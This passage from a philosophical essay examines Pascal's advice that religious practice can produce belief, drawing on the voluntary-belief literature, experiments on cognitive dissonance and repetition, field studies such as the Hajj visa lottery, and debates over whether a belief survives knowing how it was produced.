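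As an example of such a choice, Jackson quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's account of his own conversion. Van Inwagen had a mental image of the whole physical universe, and he had always felt that it existed without depending on anything else. For a time he could switch at will between seeing it that way and seeing it as dependent on something beyond it, much as people can switch between seeing a duck and a rabbit in the famous drawing. Jackson notes that van Inwagen may be describing how things seemed to him and not what he believed. If so, he had direct control over how he pictured the universe, and any control over his belief came from choosing which picture to dwell on.

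The most obvious difficulty for Jackson comes from the *Pensées*. If reason cannot settle whether God exists, as Pascal says, the unbeliever's evidence seems to leave him free to believe either way, yet he reports that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Jackson does not claim that everyone can choose. A person has to feel torn and realise that his evidence is inconclusive, and nothing else can be preventing him from believing. She suggests that people who are not in this state may be able to reach it by imagining that the other view is true or by dwelling on the evidence for it, which is close to Pascal's advice. However, someone who dwells on the evidence for one side until he can believe it may no longer be a good judge of whether the evidence was balanced. Jackson compares the process to the way W. K. Clifford's shipowner talked himself into thinking an unsound ship safe, though she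 thinks that it need not be a bad thing.

Rik Peels describes a rarer kind of case, in which a belief makes itself true. A scientist who can read minds perfectly promises to give you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. Here the reward for believing is also evidence that the belief will be true, so even Hieronymi's objection seems not to apply. Pascal's case is different because believing in God does not make it more likely that God exists.

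Matthias Steup uses a compatibilist account of free will to argue that beliefs can be free. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided that it came about in the right way, for example by responding to the person's reasons. Steup points out that beliefs respond to reasons too. *Believing intentionally* (Steup 2017) gives examples of people who have reasons for and against a proposition, deliberate about what attitude to take, and then take it because they decided to. Steup calls it "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes an action free but responding to evidence does not make a belief free. He may be right that a juror who weighs the testimony and reaches a verdict believes it freely. This would not help Pascal's unbeliever, who has already followed his reasons as far as they go and wants a belief that they have not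 led him to.

### What people think about choosing beliefs

Bennett said that most people who think about voluntary belief find the idea absurd. In *Choosing and refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2017) asked people what they thought, starting from a real case. Erskine Bowles, President Clinton's chief of staff, told a grand jury that Clinton had denied the affair with Monica Lewinsky to his face, and added, "And if I didn't believe him, I couldn't stay. So I believe him."

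In one experiment, 350 Americans recruited online each read a story about Mrs. Platters, chief of staff to a state governor. In one version, the governor says that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a certain bill will pass. She wants to stay, so she chooses to believe it. In other versions, he requires a different state of mind, such as knowing, intending or wanting. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that she could choose the required state. Belief averaged 5.58, the highest of the ten states, and the average across all ten was 4.88. Participants were less sure that she now believed because she had chosen to, and their answers to that question did not differ significantly from the neutral midpoint. In a second experiment, with 334 participants and a story about extraterrestrials, belief again scored highest, at 6.0, and this time participants tended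 to agree that the choice had worked, at 4.97.

A later experiment tested whether evidence made any difference. The 213 participants read about Malcolm, who has planned a party in the park. The forecast gives a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of rain, and he tells himself either that he chooses to believe it will rain or that he refuses to. Participants rated his belief at 5.63 on average when he chose to believe in rain at 5%, and at 2.54 when he refused to believe in it at 95%. Another 128 people judged a version in which he either read that showers were likely or saw what looked like drops on the window sill. They denied that he believed it was raining when he had refused to believe the report (2.48), but were undecided when he had refused to believe what he saw (3.94).

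Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is conceptually possible, and probably psychologically possible too, because people who made basic mistakes about belief would not understand each other so well. They have a point against Bennett, since participants evidently did not find the idea absurd. Their case that voluntary belief is psychologically possible is much weaker, because participants had only Malcolm's own word to go on, and people often say "I refuse to believe it" to express a conviction they already have.

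Nikolaj Nottelmann, Anthony Booth and Rune Lomholt replied in 2023 that Turri and colleagues had assumed that participants had direct control in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in their own studies tended to call a belief chosen even when the person had plainly acquired it by indirect means. By that standard, Pascal's convert chose his belief, even though he needed months of attending mass to acquire it. Nottelmann and his colleagues conclude that people who ignore the distinction between direct and indirect control cannot provide much evidence about whether anyone has direct control. Turri and colleagues asked in one experiment whether a man who chose to believe formed the belief "immediately", and they report that the pattern held. This answers part of the objection, but the experiment still tested what people think about a character in a story.

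In 2020, Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people attribute more voluntary control over beliefs to others than to themselves. According to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*, participants judging other people were more likely to rely on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano told the site that people's sense that they have little control over their own beliefs is probably closer to the truth, though psychologists have not settled the matter. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin also report four studies in which people credited others with at least moderate control over many states of mind.

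Because Mrs. Platters and Malcolm are other people, participants may have credited them with a control over belief that participants would not have claimed for themselves. People know the evidence behind their own beliefs but usually not the evidence behind a stranger's. Believers who tell an unbeliever that he could believe if he wanted to may be making this mistake, which Pascal avoids.

### Responsibility without direct control

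If Hieronymi is right, nobody can take up Pascal's offer on the spot, but Pascal never asked anyone to. As Jackson (2021) explains in *The ethics of religious belief*, the philosopher Stephen Davis defends Pascal's advice by arguing that indirect control is enough, at least when reason cannot discover the truth, the person has to choose one way or the other, and the person strongly wants to believe. Davis also advises the person to commit publicly, look for evidence for God, have long conversations with intelligent believers, find new interpretations of whatever causes doubt, and never question the religion's central claims.

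Davis also remarks that everyone has to be selective about evidence, because nobody has time to look at all of it. This is true, but people can limit the evidence they consider to save time without choosing it to support a particular answer. A judge who hears only ten of forty witnesses is being selective, and she is doing something quite different if she picks those ten because they all support the defence.

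Denying that people directly control their beliefs does not excuse them from responsibility for those beliefs. Feldman thinks people can have obligations about belief that they are unable to fulfil, because such obligations come with a role. A lifeguard ought to save both of two drowning swimmers, even if they are too far apart for her to reach them both. This explains how people can have such obligations, but not why they are sometimes blamed for their beliefs, since hardly anyone would blame the lifeguard.

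Peels explains such blame through influence. He argues that a person is responsible for a belief if he had control over factors that influenced it, and that he holds it responsibly if he met his intellectual obligations along the way or had an excuse for neglecting them. A man who believes that his neighbour is a thief may be unable to stop believing it this afternoon, but he could have refused to listen to gossip or asked the neighbour for his side of the story. Peels uses the same idea against Steup. He thinks nobody would hold a man responsible for beliefs that responded to reasons if the man could do nothing to influence them, by gathering evidence or by cultivating better habits of thought.

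Alston accepted that people influence their beliefs and can be to blame for how they do it. He denied that whether they are to blame determines whether a belief is justified. For example, a boy whose only teacher taught him a bad way to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones may have done nothing wrong, but his belief about the mushroom in his hand is still badly founded. Similarly, Pascal's convert might be blameless but have no good grounds for believing in God.

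Rettler instead holds that people can decide to reflect critically on their reasons for a belief, which affects whether they keep holding it. She calls this indirect reflective control. She distinguishes it from intending to believe a particular proposition and taking steps to do so, such as looking only for confirming evidence, spending time only with believers, and confidently repeating the claim to oneself and others. She grants that this second method sometimes works, but thinks it is so difficult that it can't explain why people are accountable for so many of their beliefs. She also thinks it would be the wrong explanation, because blaming someone for a belief makes sense only if they can understand the reasons against it and respond to them.

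Rettler also thinks it fair to urge people to have faith, which she takes to be a kind of belief, when they have reasons for it that they have not yet recognised. One can then expect them to think about those reasons, though not to believe at once. It is not fair if the only reason to have faith is that it would make them happy or popular. On this view, Pascal could fairly press the unbeliever to read Scripture and consider the proofs, but the promised reward would not be enough without them.

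The steps that Rettler sets aside closely resemble those Pascal and Davis recommend, and they may weaken the capacity that she thinks makes people answerable for their beliefs. A man who has spent years never questioning the central claims of his religion is likely to be worse at questioning them, so on her account he would seem to become less answerable for his belief as the practice takes effect. Peels could still hold him responsible, because he chose his company and habits while he was able to think about where they would lead.

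## What experiments and field studies show about practice changing belief

Nobody has randomly assigned unbelievers to years of religious practice, the experiment that would decide between Pascal and Alston. But psychologists have tested several ways practice might change people's minds, and economists have studied cases in which chance decided who took part in an intense religious activity.

In some of these studies, researchers asked people whether a statement was true, which comes closest to measuring belief. More often they measured attitudes, meaning how favourably people regard something, or asked people what they do or have experienced. A man could come to like church, pray every day and feel that someone was listening, and still not believe that God exists.

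### Acting against one's opinion

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts clash, such as "I found this dull" and "I have just told someone it was fun". They can relieve it by deciding that the thing was not so dull after all. Someone with a good excuse for what he said should feel less discomfort and have less need to change his mind. Festinger treated the amount of dissonance as depending on the fraction D/(D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that clash with the act and C for those that support it. A large payment for the lie adds to C and makes the fraction smaller, so the theory predicts that a small payment will change a person's opinion more than a large one.

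In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. The next participant, who was really a student working for the experimenters, said that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men assured her it was very interesting.

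Afterwards an interviewer who did not know what each man had been paid asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). Students in a control group, who had not praised the tasks to anyone, gave an average rating of −0.45. Those paid twenty dollars averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different from the control group, while those paid one dollar averaged +1.35.

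If dissonance theory is right, Pascal's offer is a poor way to change a man's mind. The unbeliever would be taking holy water for the largest reward anyone could offer, so he would have ample reason to act against his opinion and little discomfort to relieve by changing it. A young man who goes to mass because his grandmother mildly prefers it would be more like the students who were paid a dollar to lie, and so more likely to come to believe.

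Later experimenters usually asked students to write in favour of a policy they opposed, and reminded some of them that they were free to refuse. This reminder served the same purpose as the small payment, since students who chose to write the essay could not explain it as following orders. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the design in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, modelling it on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with only ten students in each group. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822.

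In most of the laboratories, students had five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse and told a second group to begin. A third group wrote about other topics they wanted future committees to look into. All the students then rated their agreement with raising fees on a scale from 1 to 9. The reminded group averaged 2.60, the instructed group 2.66 and the third group 2.14. The reminder made no detectable difference to agreement, although the reminded students did report feeling freer.

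Writing the arguments had a small effect, but the students who wrote in favour of higher fees were still firmly against them. The reminded group's average was 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) above the third group's. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a student picked at random from the reminded group would be more favourable to the increase than one from the third group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

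Most of the laboratories had also asked students for their opinion at least a week earlier. Since then, students in the reminded group had moved towards the increase by 1.00 point on average, and students in the third group, who had written nothing in its favour, by 0.47. The essays therefore seem to have caused about half of the reminded group's change.

Vaidis and colleagues also included students who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side. Earlier experimenters had usually dropped such people, which biases the result, because those with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change. When Vaidis and colleagues dropped them for comparison, the effect of writing rose from 0.26 to 0.31 standard deviations. Festinger and Carlsmith had left out three students who refused to be hired and two who told the woman that the tasks were boring.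 Judging Pascal's method by regular churchgoers has the same problem, since it leaves out people who tried the method and gave up.

Some dissonance researchers objected that the instructed students had still felt fairly free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that in nine earlier studies the instructed participants had felt even freer, yet the researchers still reported support for the theory. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, of which only three averaged more than fifty people per group and none was preregistered. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. But the evidence that people change their opinions more when they feel free to refuse now looks weak.

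### Inferring an opinion from one's own conduct

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation, which he called self-perception theory. He thought that people who are unsure of their own attitudes infer them from their behaviour, much as an observer would. A woman who notices that she always walks home through the park may conclude that she likes the park, without feeling any discomfort first. Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to people who had not taken part. They guessed that the student paid one dollar had enjoyed the tasks more than the student paid twenty.

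On Bem's theory, a man who notices that he crosses himself with holy water every Sunday might conclude that he believes. But Bem's observers took the money into account, and the unbeliever knows that he is taking holy water because Pascal recommended it to cure unbelief. An observer who knew this would not infer that he had faith. The theory fits better with someone who started going to church for no particular reason and has never asked himself why he still goes.

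Vaidis and colleagues think their results count against Bem's explanation. Students in the reminded group rated how conflicted they had felt at 2.61 on a five-point scale, against 1.89 for those who wrote about other topics, and they reported slightly more discomfort. Self-perception theory gives no reason to expect this. However, a person can feel uncomfortable about an essay and still infer an opinion from having written it. The results are also a problem for the dissonance explanation, because the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the increase, not more. Those who changed their minds may have felt better as a result, but the researchers found no evidence that discomfort caused the change.

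A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. Festinger and Carlsmith mention two studies from the 1950s by Irving Janis and Bert King, who had people improvise a speech for a view they did not hold. The speakers' opinions moved further than those of people who only listened or who read out a prepared speech. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

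If it is correct, the experiments give little support to Pascal's advice, because people can take holy water without thinking of any reason to believe in God. Davis's advice, which includes looking for evidence, is closer to what the students did.

### Repetition and trained attention

A Catholic who goes to mass every Sunday hears and recites the same statements hundreds of times. Psychologists call the tendency to find repeated statements more believable the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino read students lists of plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. A few of the statements appeared in every session. The students' confidence in these rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in the others hardly changed. The effect was the same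 for true and false statements.

This study measured something close to credence, and its results support Pascal's remark that a man who is told often enough that he is a fool will believe it. But the statements were minor facts that the students had no strong views about. Someone who has thought about God for years and found the arguments unconvincing is in a different position, and he also knows why the congregation keeps repeating the creed. His confidence could rise slightly and he could still not believe.

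Religious practice also trains attention. Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted (2013), in *Lord, Teach Us to Pray*, randomly assigned Christians to different daily exercises for about a month. Some prayed by imagining scenes from the Bible as vividly as they could, including what they would see, hear and touch. Others listened to lectures on the Gospels. Afterwards, the prayer group reported more vivid mental images than the lecture group, and more unusual sensory experiences, such as hearing or feeling something that was not physically there.

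The researchers measured experience and mental imagery in people who already believed in God. Their findings suggest a route to belief that Pascal does not mention in the wager. Someone who practised this kind of prayer might have an experience that seemed to come from God, and might reasonably feel that he had new evidence. But the exercise taught people to imagine biblical scenes vividly, so we would expect it to produce such experiences whether or not God exists.

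### The Hajj lottery

Experiments lasting an hour or a month are very different from joining the life of a church. The large study of religious practice that comes closest to this is about the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca that Islam requires of those who can afford it. Pakistani pilgrims typically spend about forty days there praying with Muslims from all over the world, and more than two million people take part in the rites.

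Comparing pilgrims with people who stayed at home would not show what the pilgrimage does, because people who decide to go are probably more devout than their neighbours and may already be growing more so. A difference that comes from who joins is called a selection effect. The same problem arises when someone credits churchgoing for the belief of regular churchgoers.

Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, avoided most of this problem because Pakistan allocates many of its pilgrimage visas by lottery. About 135,000 people entered the draw for the Hajj of January 2006, and 59% won. Winners and losers had all wanted to go, so on average they should have differed only in luck. Survey teams interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants in Punjab five to eight months after the pilgrimage. Almost all the winners had gone, but so had 11% of the losers, through private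 operators or special quotas. The economists allowed for this in their estimates.

The pilgrimage raised pilgrims' scores on an index of self-reported prayer, fasting and Qur'an recitation by 0.16 standard deviations. It almost doubled the proportion who regularly fasted outside Ramadan, to about 9%. It also moved pilgrims towards the Islam of the people around them in Mecca, lowering their scores on an index of local beliefs by 0.10 standard deviations. These included beliefs about the use of amulets, visits to the tombs of saints and the need to provide a dowry, which are common in South Asia but not among Muslims elsewhere.

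The pilgrims were also 22% more likely than the other applicants to say that people of different religions are equal. The share who said that Osama bin Laden's goals were wrong rose from 6.8% to 13.1%, and the share who thought women were spiritually better than men rose from 11% to 17%. But the pilgrims did not gain formal religious knowledge, and they were no more willing to question Islamic inheritance law or a husband's authority at home.

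The economists think that meeting Muslims from other countries explains more of this than the rites do. Apart from Saudis, Indonesians were the largest foreign group the pilgrims met, and the pilgrims' views of Indonesians improved the most. Pilgrims who travelled in small parties, and so had more chance to mix with strangers, learned more about the world and thought better of other nationalities. The evidence on party size is weaker than the main results, because people in small parties may have differed in other ways.

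If this explanation is right, some of the change came from learning. A Pakistani woman who sees devout Indonesian women dealing with men as equals has new evidence about what Islam permits. Pascal wanted the unbeliever to learn what to do from earlier converts, but he did not suggest that their company would give the unbeliever better evidence about God.

All the evidence comes from what people told an interviewer. Pilgrims may feel that they ought to sound more pious, or may feel freer to voice opinions they already held. The economists found no sign that pilgrims gained social standing when they came home, which makes pressure from neighbours a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The teams also interviewed a larger share of the winners than of the losers (66.5% against 60.0%), though the results were much the same in a smaller sample with nearly equal rates.

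The main difference between this study and Pascal's case is that every applicant was already a Muslim and wanted to go to Mecca. The pilgrimage made believers practise more and changed some of their opinions about their religion, but the study could not test whether a similar journey would persuade an atheist. The effect on an atheist might be larger, because his beliefs have more room to change, or there might be none.

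### A religious programme in the Philippines

Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2020), in *Randomizing religion*, studied an evangelical Protestant programme that taught Christian values and theology to very poor households in the Philippines. They randomly assigned thousands of households to receive the programme or not, then compared them. Since these households had not applied for religious instruction, the objection that participants were already keen applies less to this study than to the Hajj study.

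Six months after the programme ended, the households that had received it were more religious than the others. Two years later, they no longer practised or felt their religion more intensely than the others, but they were still more likely to be Protestant and less likely to be Catholic.

The effect on religious intensity therefore seems to have faded within thirty months, while the effect on church membership lasted longer. The fading fits Pascal's view that the automaton needs constant practice. The lasting difference in membership may mean that families changed their minds about Catholic doctrine, or that they kept going to a church where they had made friends. Most of these people were probably already Christians, so the study does not show that teaching can make unbelievers believe.

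The two field studies also bear on Pascal's claim that the man would be better off in this life whether or not God exists. Six months after the programme, the Filipino households had higher incomes, but they did not report greater life satisfaction and thought themselves poorer compared with others. The Hajj did not change pilgrims' life satisfaction either, and women who had been on it reported more distress than women who had not. Pilgrims became more tolerant, which Pascal might count among the virtues he promised, but neither study supports his confidence that a religious life is happier.

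### People who do not join

Both randomised studies measured average effects on people who took part in religious activities, but did not count how many people tried a new religion and turned it down. Sociologists who studied the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, came closer to counting them. Many people in the 1970s suspected the church of brainwashing recruits at residential workshops.

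For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty became lasting members. All of them had been interested enough to come, and they had spent days with committed believers who wanted to convince them.

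Barker counted membership, which is conduct rather than belief. Some people who stayed away may have found the teachings convincing but not wanted to give up their jobs, and some members may have had doubts. Her figures also do not separate the effect of the workshops from that of the guests' character, because guests were not assigned at random. But they are evidence against the idea that a short immersion will convert most people. Pascal might reply that a few days is not long enough. However, most of those who stayed longer had already liked what they heard, so their eventual belief is poor evidence of what the same practice would do to everyone else.

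In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark examined who joined the Unification Church by observing a small group of its early American followers in California. They found that people converted when they had formed close ties with members and had few or weak ties with outsiders who might object. Some people who heard the same doctrine but made no friends in the group did not convert. Lofland and Stark also distinguished people who only professed the faith from those who had given their lives to it.

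Pascal would probably have agreed that company matters. Lofland and Stark observed a few people who had chosen their own friends, so friendship may have led people to believe, or people already attracted to a doctrine may have been more likely to befriend those who taught it. The Hajj study gives better evidence that company changes opinions because a lottery decided who spent a month among foreign pilgrims, though the changes were smaller than conversion.

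### How often, how strongly and for how long

None of these studies followed unbelievers who wanted to believe and did as Pascal advised. Barker's figure of fewer than one in twenty is the best available estimate of how often immersion leads to lasting commitment. It comes from a new, unpopular and demanding movement, so the rate may be higher for an unbeliever who goes to mass in a Catholic country where his family already believes. Even so, Pascal's promise that the practice "will make you believe" is much too confident.

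The randomised studies found changes of about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in opinions and religious practice. Changes of this size can matter across a whole population, but the average could come from a slight shift in almost everyone or a large shift in a few people. In the second case, Pascal's advice might work very well for some unbelievers, though nobody knows how to tell in advance which ones.

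The Hajj's effects lasted at least five months, and in the Philippines the difference in religious intensity had disappeared within thirty months of the programme's end. This fits Pascal's view that the practice has to continue for the belief to last. It would be hard to test whether belief lasts in people who keep practising, because those who find they cannot believe are more likely to stop.

The evidence fits Pascal's hope of making people wish that religion were true much better than it fits his promise that practice would bring belief. Taking part in religious life among believers can make people practise more and think better of some of the people they meet, which might lead an unbeliever to wish he shared their faith.

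## Whether a belief survives knowing how it was produced

If Pascal's method works, the unbeliever comes to believe in God but still remembers that he began taking holy water because of a bet, at a time when he thought reason could not settle the question. Davis, in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, imagines a convert called Jones in this position. Anyone may lapse into doubt, but Jones also has a nagging suspicion that he believes in God because he hypnotised himself, and that this is probably not a good reason. People who came to faith in other ways don't have this worry.

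Knowing how his belief was produced might make Jones stop believing, or he might go on believing when he ought to stop. Whether he can keep his belief and whether he should are different questions, and philosophers have mostly discussed them separately.

### Whether the convert has to forget

The social theorist Jon Elster thought that Jones could not keep his belief unless he forgot how he had acquired it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he held that nobody can believe something while also believing that he holds the belief because he decided to. Cook, in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, quotes this principle and finds a similar one in David Pears, who thought that people who talk themselves into a belief must at some stage lose sight of their motive. On this view, a man who decides to believe in God must also make himself forget the decision. This is hard to do on purpose, since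 remembering the plan means remembering the decision. Bennett's Credamites forget automatically, but Pascal's convert has no such help unless *abêtira* is meant to provide it, since a man who has lost the habit of examining his beliefs will seldom ask where this one came from.

Cook rejects the principle and argues against it with a story. Nick, an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college, has always believed the biblical account of creation. He suspects that he has no future as a biologist with these views and does not want to spend his life pretending, so he decides to believe in evolution. He knows some psychology and expects that admired teachers, social pressure and the strain of relying on evolutionary theory in every class and exam will change his mind, so he goes to Harvard for his doctorate. Six years later he accepts evolution. He remembers the whole plan and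 smiles at how ignorant he was to think he needed one.

Nick can remember all this comfortably because his standards of evidence changed along with his belief. He used to treat Scripture, taken literally, as the final authority on disputed questions. He now thinks this was a mistake, and he attributes his old belief to superstition and the influence of his parents and teachers. The younger Nick would have explained the older one's belief in much the same way, as the effect of prestige and social pressure. Cook argues that because each can explain away the other's belief, the older Nick can keep his without forgetting or hiding anything.

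If the story is coherent, Elster's principle is false. But the story is easy to accept because most readers think that Nick ended up with the truth and must have seen plenty of good evidence in six years of biology. Cook anticipates this and says that an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could turn himself into a creationist by the same method, again without deceiving himself. That biologist would smile at his former self just as Nick does, but his new belief would be false. So remembering his decision without discomfort gives a convert no reason to conclude that his belief is well founded.

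### What keeps the belief going

Barbara Winters defended a weaker principle than Elster's in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, nobody can believe both that he holds a certain belief and that it "originated and is sustained" in a way that has no connection with its truth. Both conditions must hold, so Winters thinks a person can keep a belief that he thinks had a disreputable origin if he takes himself to have better grounds for it now.

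*“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?* uses Winters's examples to explain the difference between how a belief was acquired and what it now rests on. Winters may have learned from a schoolteacher where the Louvre is, but if she has since been to Paris, her belief rests on what she saw there. In another example, a woman has to decide whether to believe that a gentleman or a hungry tiger is in the next room, and then walks in without a gun. Winters allows that the woman might have come to believe at will that it was a gentleman. But the woman can regard herself as believing this only if she takes something to be a sign of its truth, such as the lack of growling.

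The same article compares a belief of this kind to marriage in a country without divorce, which people can choose to enter but not to leave. It objects that it is hard to see how what the woman acquires could be a belief, when she has no grounds at all at the moment of choosing. But it grants that this difficulty would disappear if people did something now and came to believe only later, when they thought they had grounds. Pascal recommends doing this, and by Winters's standard Pascal's convert can remember everything about the bet and still believe, as long as he thinks something connected with the truth now supports his belief.

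Davis gives a similar answer on Pascal's behalf. He suggests that Pascal expected converts to have experiences that confirmed their faith, perhaps because God would reveal himself to those who took a step towards him. They would then believe because they were rationally convinced, and would no longer need the method that got them started. If Jones's faith did not last, Pascal would say the method had failed in his case.

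However, Winters's principle concerns only what the believer takes to support his belief. The lack of growling is poor evidence, since tigers are often quiet. A convert who wants to keep his faith can always find evidence just as poor, such as a coincidence or a feeling of peace at mass. We should therefore expect most lasting converts to have reasons to offer, good or bad.

### Whether the convert has deceived himself

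*What Happens After Pascal's Wager* (Garber 2009), a lecture by the Princeton historian of philosophy Daniel Garber, is about a person who has accepted Pascal's argument and has to decide what to do next. It discusses self-deception, deciding to believe, and the ways in which beliefs depend on history. In an interview with the philosopher Gary Gutting (2014), Garber said he was already convinced that he should want to believe, but could not get from there to belief.

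A convert who has taken that step can say, as nobody could beforehand, that his passions had blinded him, that the practice let him see, and that people who have not tried it are in no position to judge. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that Pascal was recommending self-deception. According to Feser (2025), Mackie allowed that Pascal might reply in a similar way, by calling the result a deeper understanding, but objected that this begs the question.

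Mackie seems right about the man before he begins practising. If reason cannot settle whether God exists, he cannot know whether he will end up with an understanding or with the illusion of one. The objection holds less clearly afterwards, because training sometimes enables people to perceive more. A trained wine taster who says she notices differences she used to miss can prove it by telling two wines apart in a blind tasting. The convert may be right that he now perceives more, but he has no similar test to offer.

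Mackie also called the convert's belief "a hopeful delusion" and said that he would have to suppress his critical faculties to get it. Davis replies that Mackie has misread Pascal, who did not mean his method for beliefs that the evidence counts heavily against. The philosopher Jeffrey Jordan makes a similar distinction. He thinks self-deception is a danger for people who induce a belief they take to be false, but someone who thinks the evidence is balanced can know exactly how it stands and still set out to believe.

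Davis's example of an honest sceptic is a good defence of how the process begins. The sceptic tells anyone who asks that she does not believe, and that she is behaving as sincere Christians do because she hopes to learn how, so she deceives nobody. But if she succeeds, she will believe that God exists, which is hard to combine with thinking that the evidence is exactly balanced. Either she has learned something along the way or she has stopped noticing that the evidence is balanced.

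Odoj's (2025) account of self-deception in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* suggests how a believer might lose sight of where her belief came from. Odoj points out that no rule specifies how much evidence is enough. People want to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones, and each time they have to balance these aims by deciding how much evidence to require.

She illustrates this with four fathers who hear on the news that chicken may be dangerous for small children. Christopher, in ordinary circumstances, accepts the report. Andrew has a severely autistic child who will eat only pasta with chicken, so he wants to check serious sources first. Thomas, a vegetarian who dislikes having to cook chicken for his child, accepts the report at once. Gregory, who hates cooking and relies on one quick chicken dish, says the report is probably nonsense and he will wait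 for serious scientific evidence.

Odoj finds no fault with Christopher or Andrew, because she thinks people's circumstances may properly affect how much evidence they require, as long as they care about what is true. Thomas and Gregory also base their beliefs on evidence, but they require little or much of it depending on the answer they want. Odoj calls this "doxastic self-deception".

Pascal's convert risks being like Thomas. He has wanted one answer from the start, so slight evidence for it may easily satisfy him. He might argue that the stakes are enormous, but in Andrew's case high stakes were a reason to ask for more evidence. Odoj does allow for an honest believer who asks for less evidence because he would rather risk error than miss a truth, which is how she interprets William James. Such a believer should be just as easily impressed by slight evidence for other religions, since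 they could also be truths he might miss.

Odoj holds people responsible for this sort of self-deception because they can think about their own thinking and correct it. She also says they must hide what they are doing from themselves while they do it. Nick seems to be a counterexample, since he concealed nothing, but her description may fit the middle of his six years better than the end. When he was weighing a particular fossil, he could hardly have admitted to himself that he was being lenient for the sake of his career.

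If Odoj is right, a convert is better off remembering his decision than forgetting it, because he can then tell which way his standard has probably slipped. Forgetting, which Elster thought necessary, would make the belief more stable but any error in it much harder to correct.

### Upbringing and other irrelevant influences

Most people never set out to acquire their religious or philosophical beliefs, but the causes of these beliefs raise a similar worry. Slides from the University of Notre Dame's *Does What We Should Believe Depend on Why We Believe It?* begin with the rule that you should believe what seems true to you if you have no argument against it. The next question in the slides is what happens to this rule if bias explains why something seems true. The slides also include the point that many people would have different beliefs if they had been brought up differently, and the question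 of whether this should make them doubt the beliefs they have.

Philosophers call a cause of this kind an irrelevant influence, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The premise of a debunking argument is that such a cause would have produced the belief even if the belief were false, and the conclusion is that the believer should be less confident.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed an example in his own career. He did his graduate work at Oxford when he could have gone to Harvard. Years later he observed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford generally accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, generally rejected it. Cohen thought he had good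 reasons for accepting the distinction. But the Harvard philosophers knew the same arguments, and he had to suppose that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there.

Roger White argued in 2010 that learning the cause of a belief does little by itself to undermine it. He thinks that if Cohen should be less confident, it is because he has been reminded that many able philosophers disagree with him, which would matter just as much if he knew nothing about where anyone had studied. Katia Vavova, writing in 2018, gives such discoveries a larger role. She thinks people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that people should give up a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are right. That rule would leave people with almost no beliefs,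 since nobody could defend the reliability of the senses, for example, without relying on the senses.

Adam Elga proposed a related way of handling disagreement. To judge how likely he is to be right, a person should set aside his reasoning about the disputed question and ask what chance he would have given himself before he thought it through, taking into account what he has since learned about the circumstances.

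These rules count more heavily against Pascal's convert than against Cohen. Cohen did not choose Oxford in order to end up accepting a distinction, and his teachers there gave him arguments for it. The convert chose his practice because he thought it would make him believe, and he had no reason to think it would work better if God existed than if God did not. If he now sets aside whatever the practice has made seem obvious, he loses only the confidence it added, and his chance of being right is what it was when he began. If his credence in God's existence was 0.2 at the start, he has good independent reason to think his new belief is false. If it was 0.7, he does not, but he has no more reason to believe than he had before his first mass.

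The convert can reply that his earlier credence had causes too. Perhaps he grew up among mocking friends, or perhaps Pascal was right about his passions. In that case he has no particular reason to trust his earlier self, just as the older Nick sees no reason to defer to the younger one. This reply is fair, so he need not automatically return to his old credence. But to support the new one, he needs reasons that do not depend on which of his two selves is judging.

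### One convert, with and without reasons

The usual defence of converts is that the origin of a belief matters less once the believer has reasons he can assess. People often come to know a subject they took up for silly reasons. Nobody doubts what a man says about acids because he first signed up for chemistry to sit next to a girl.

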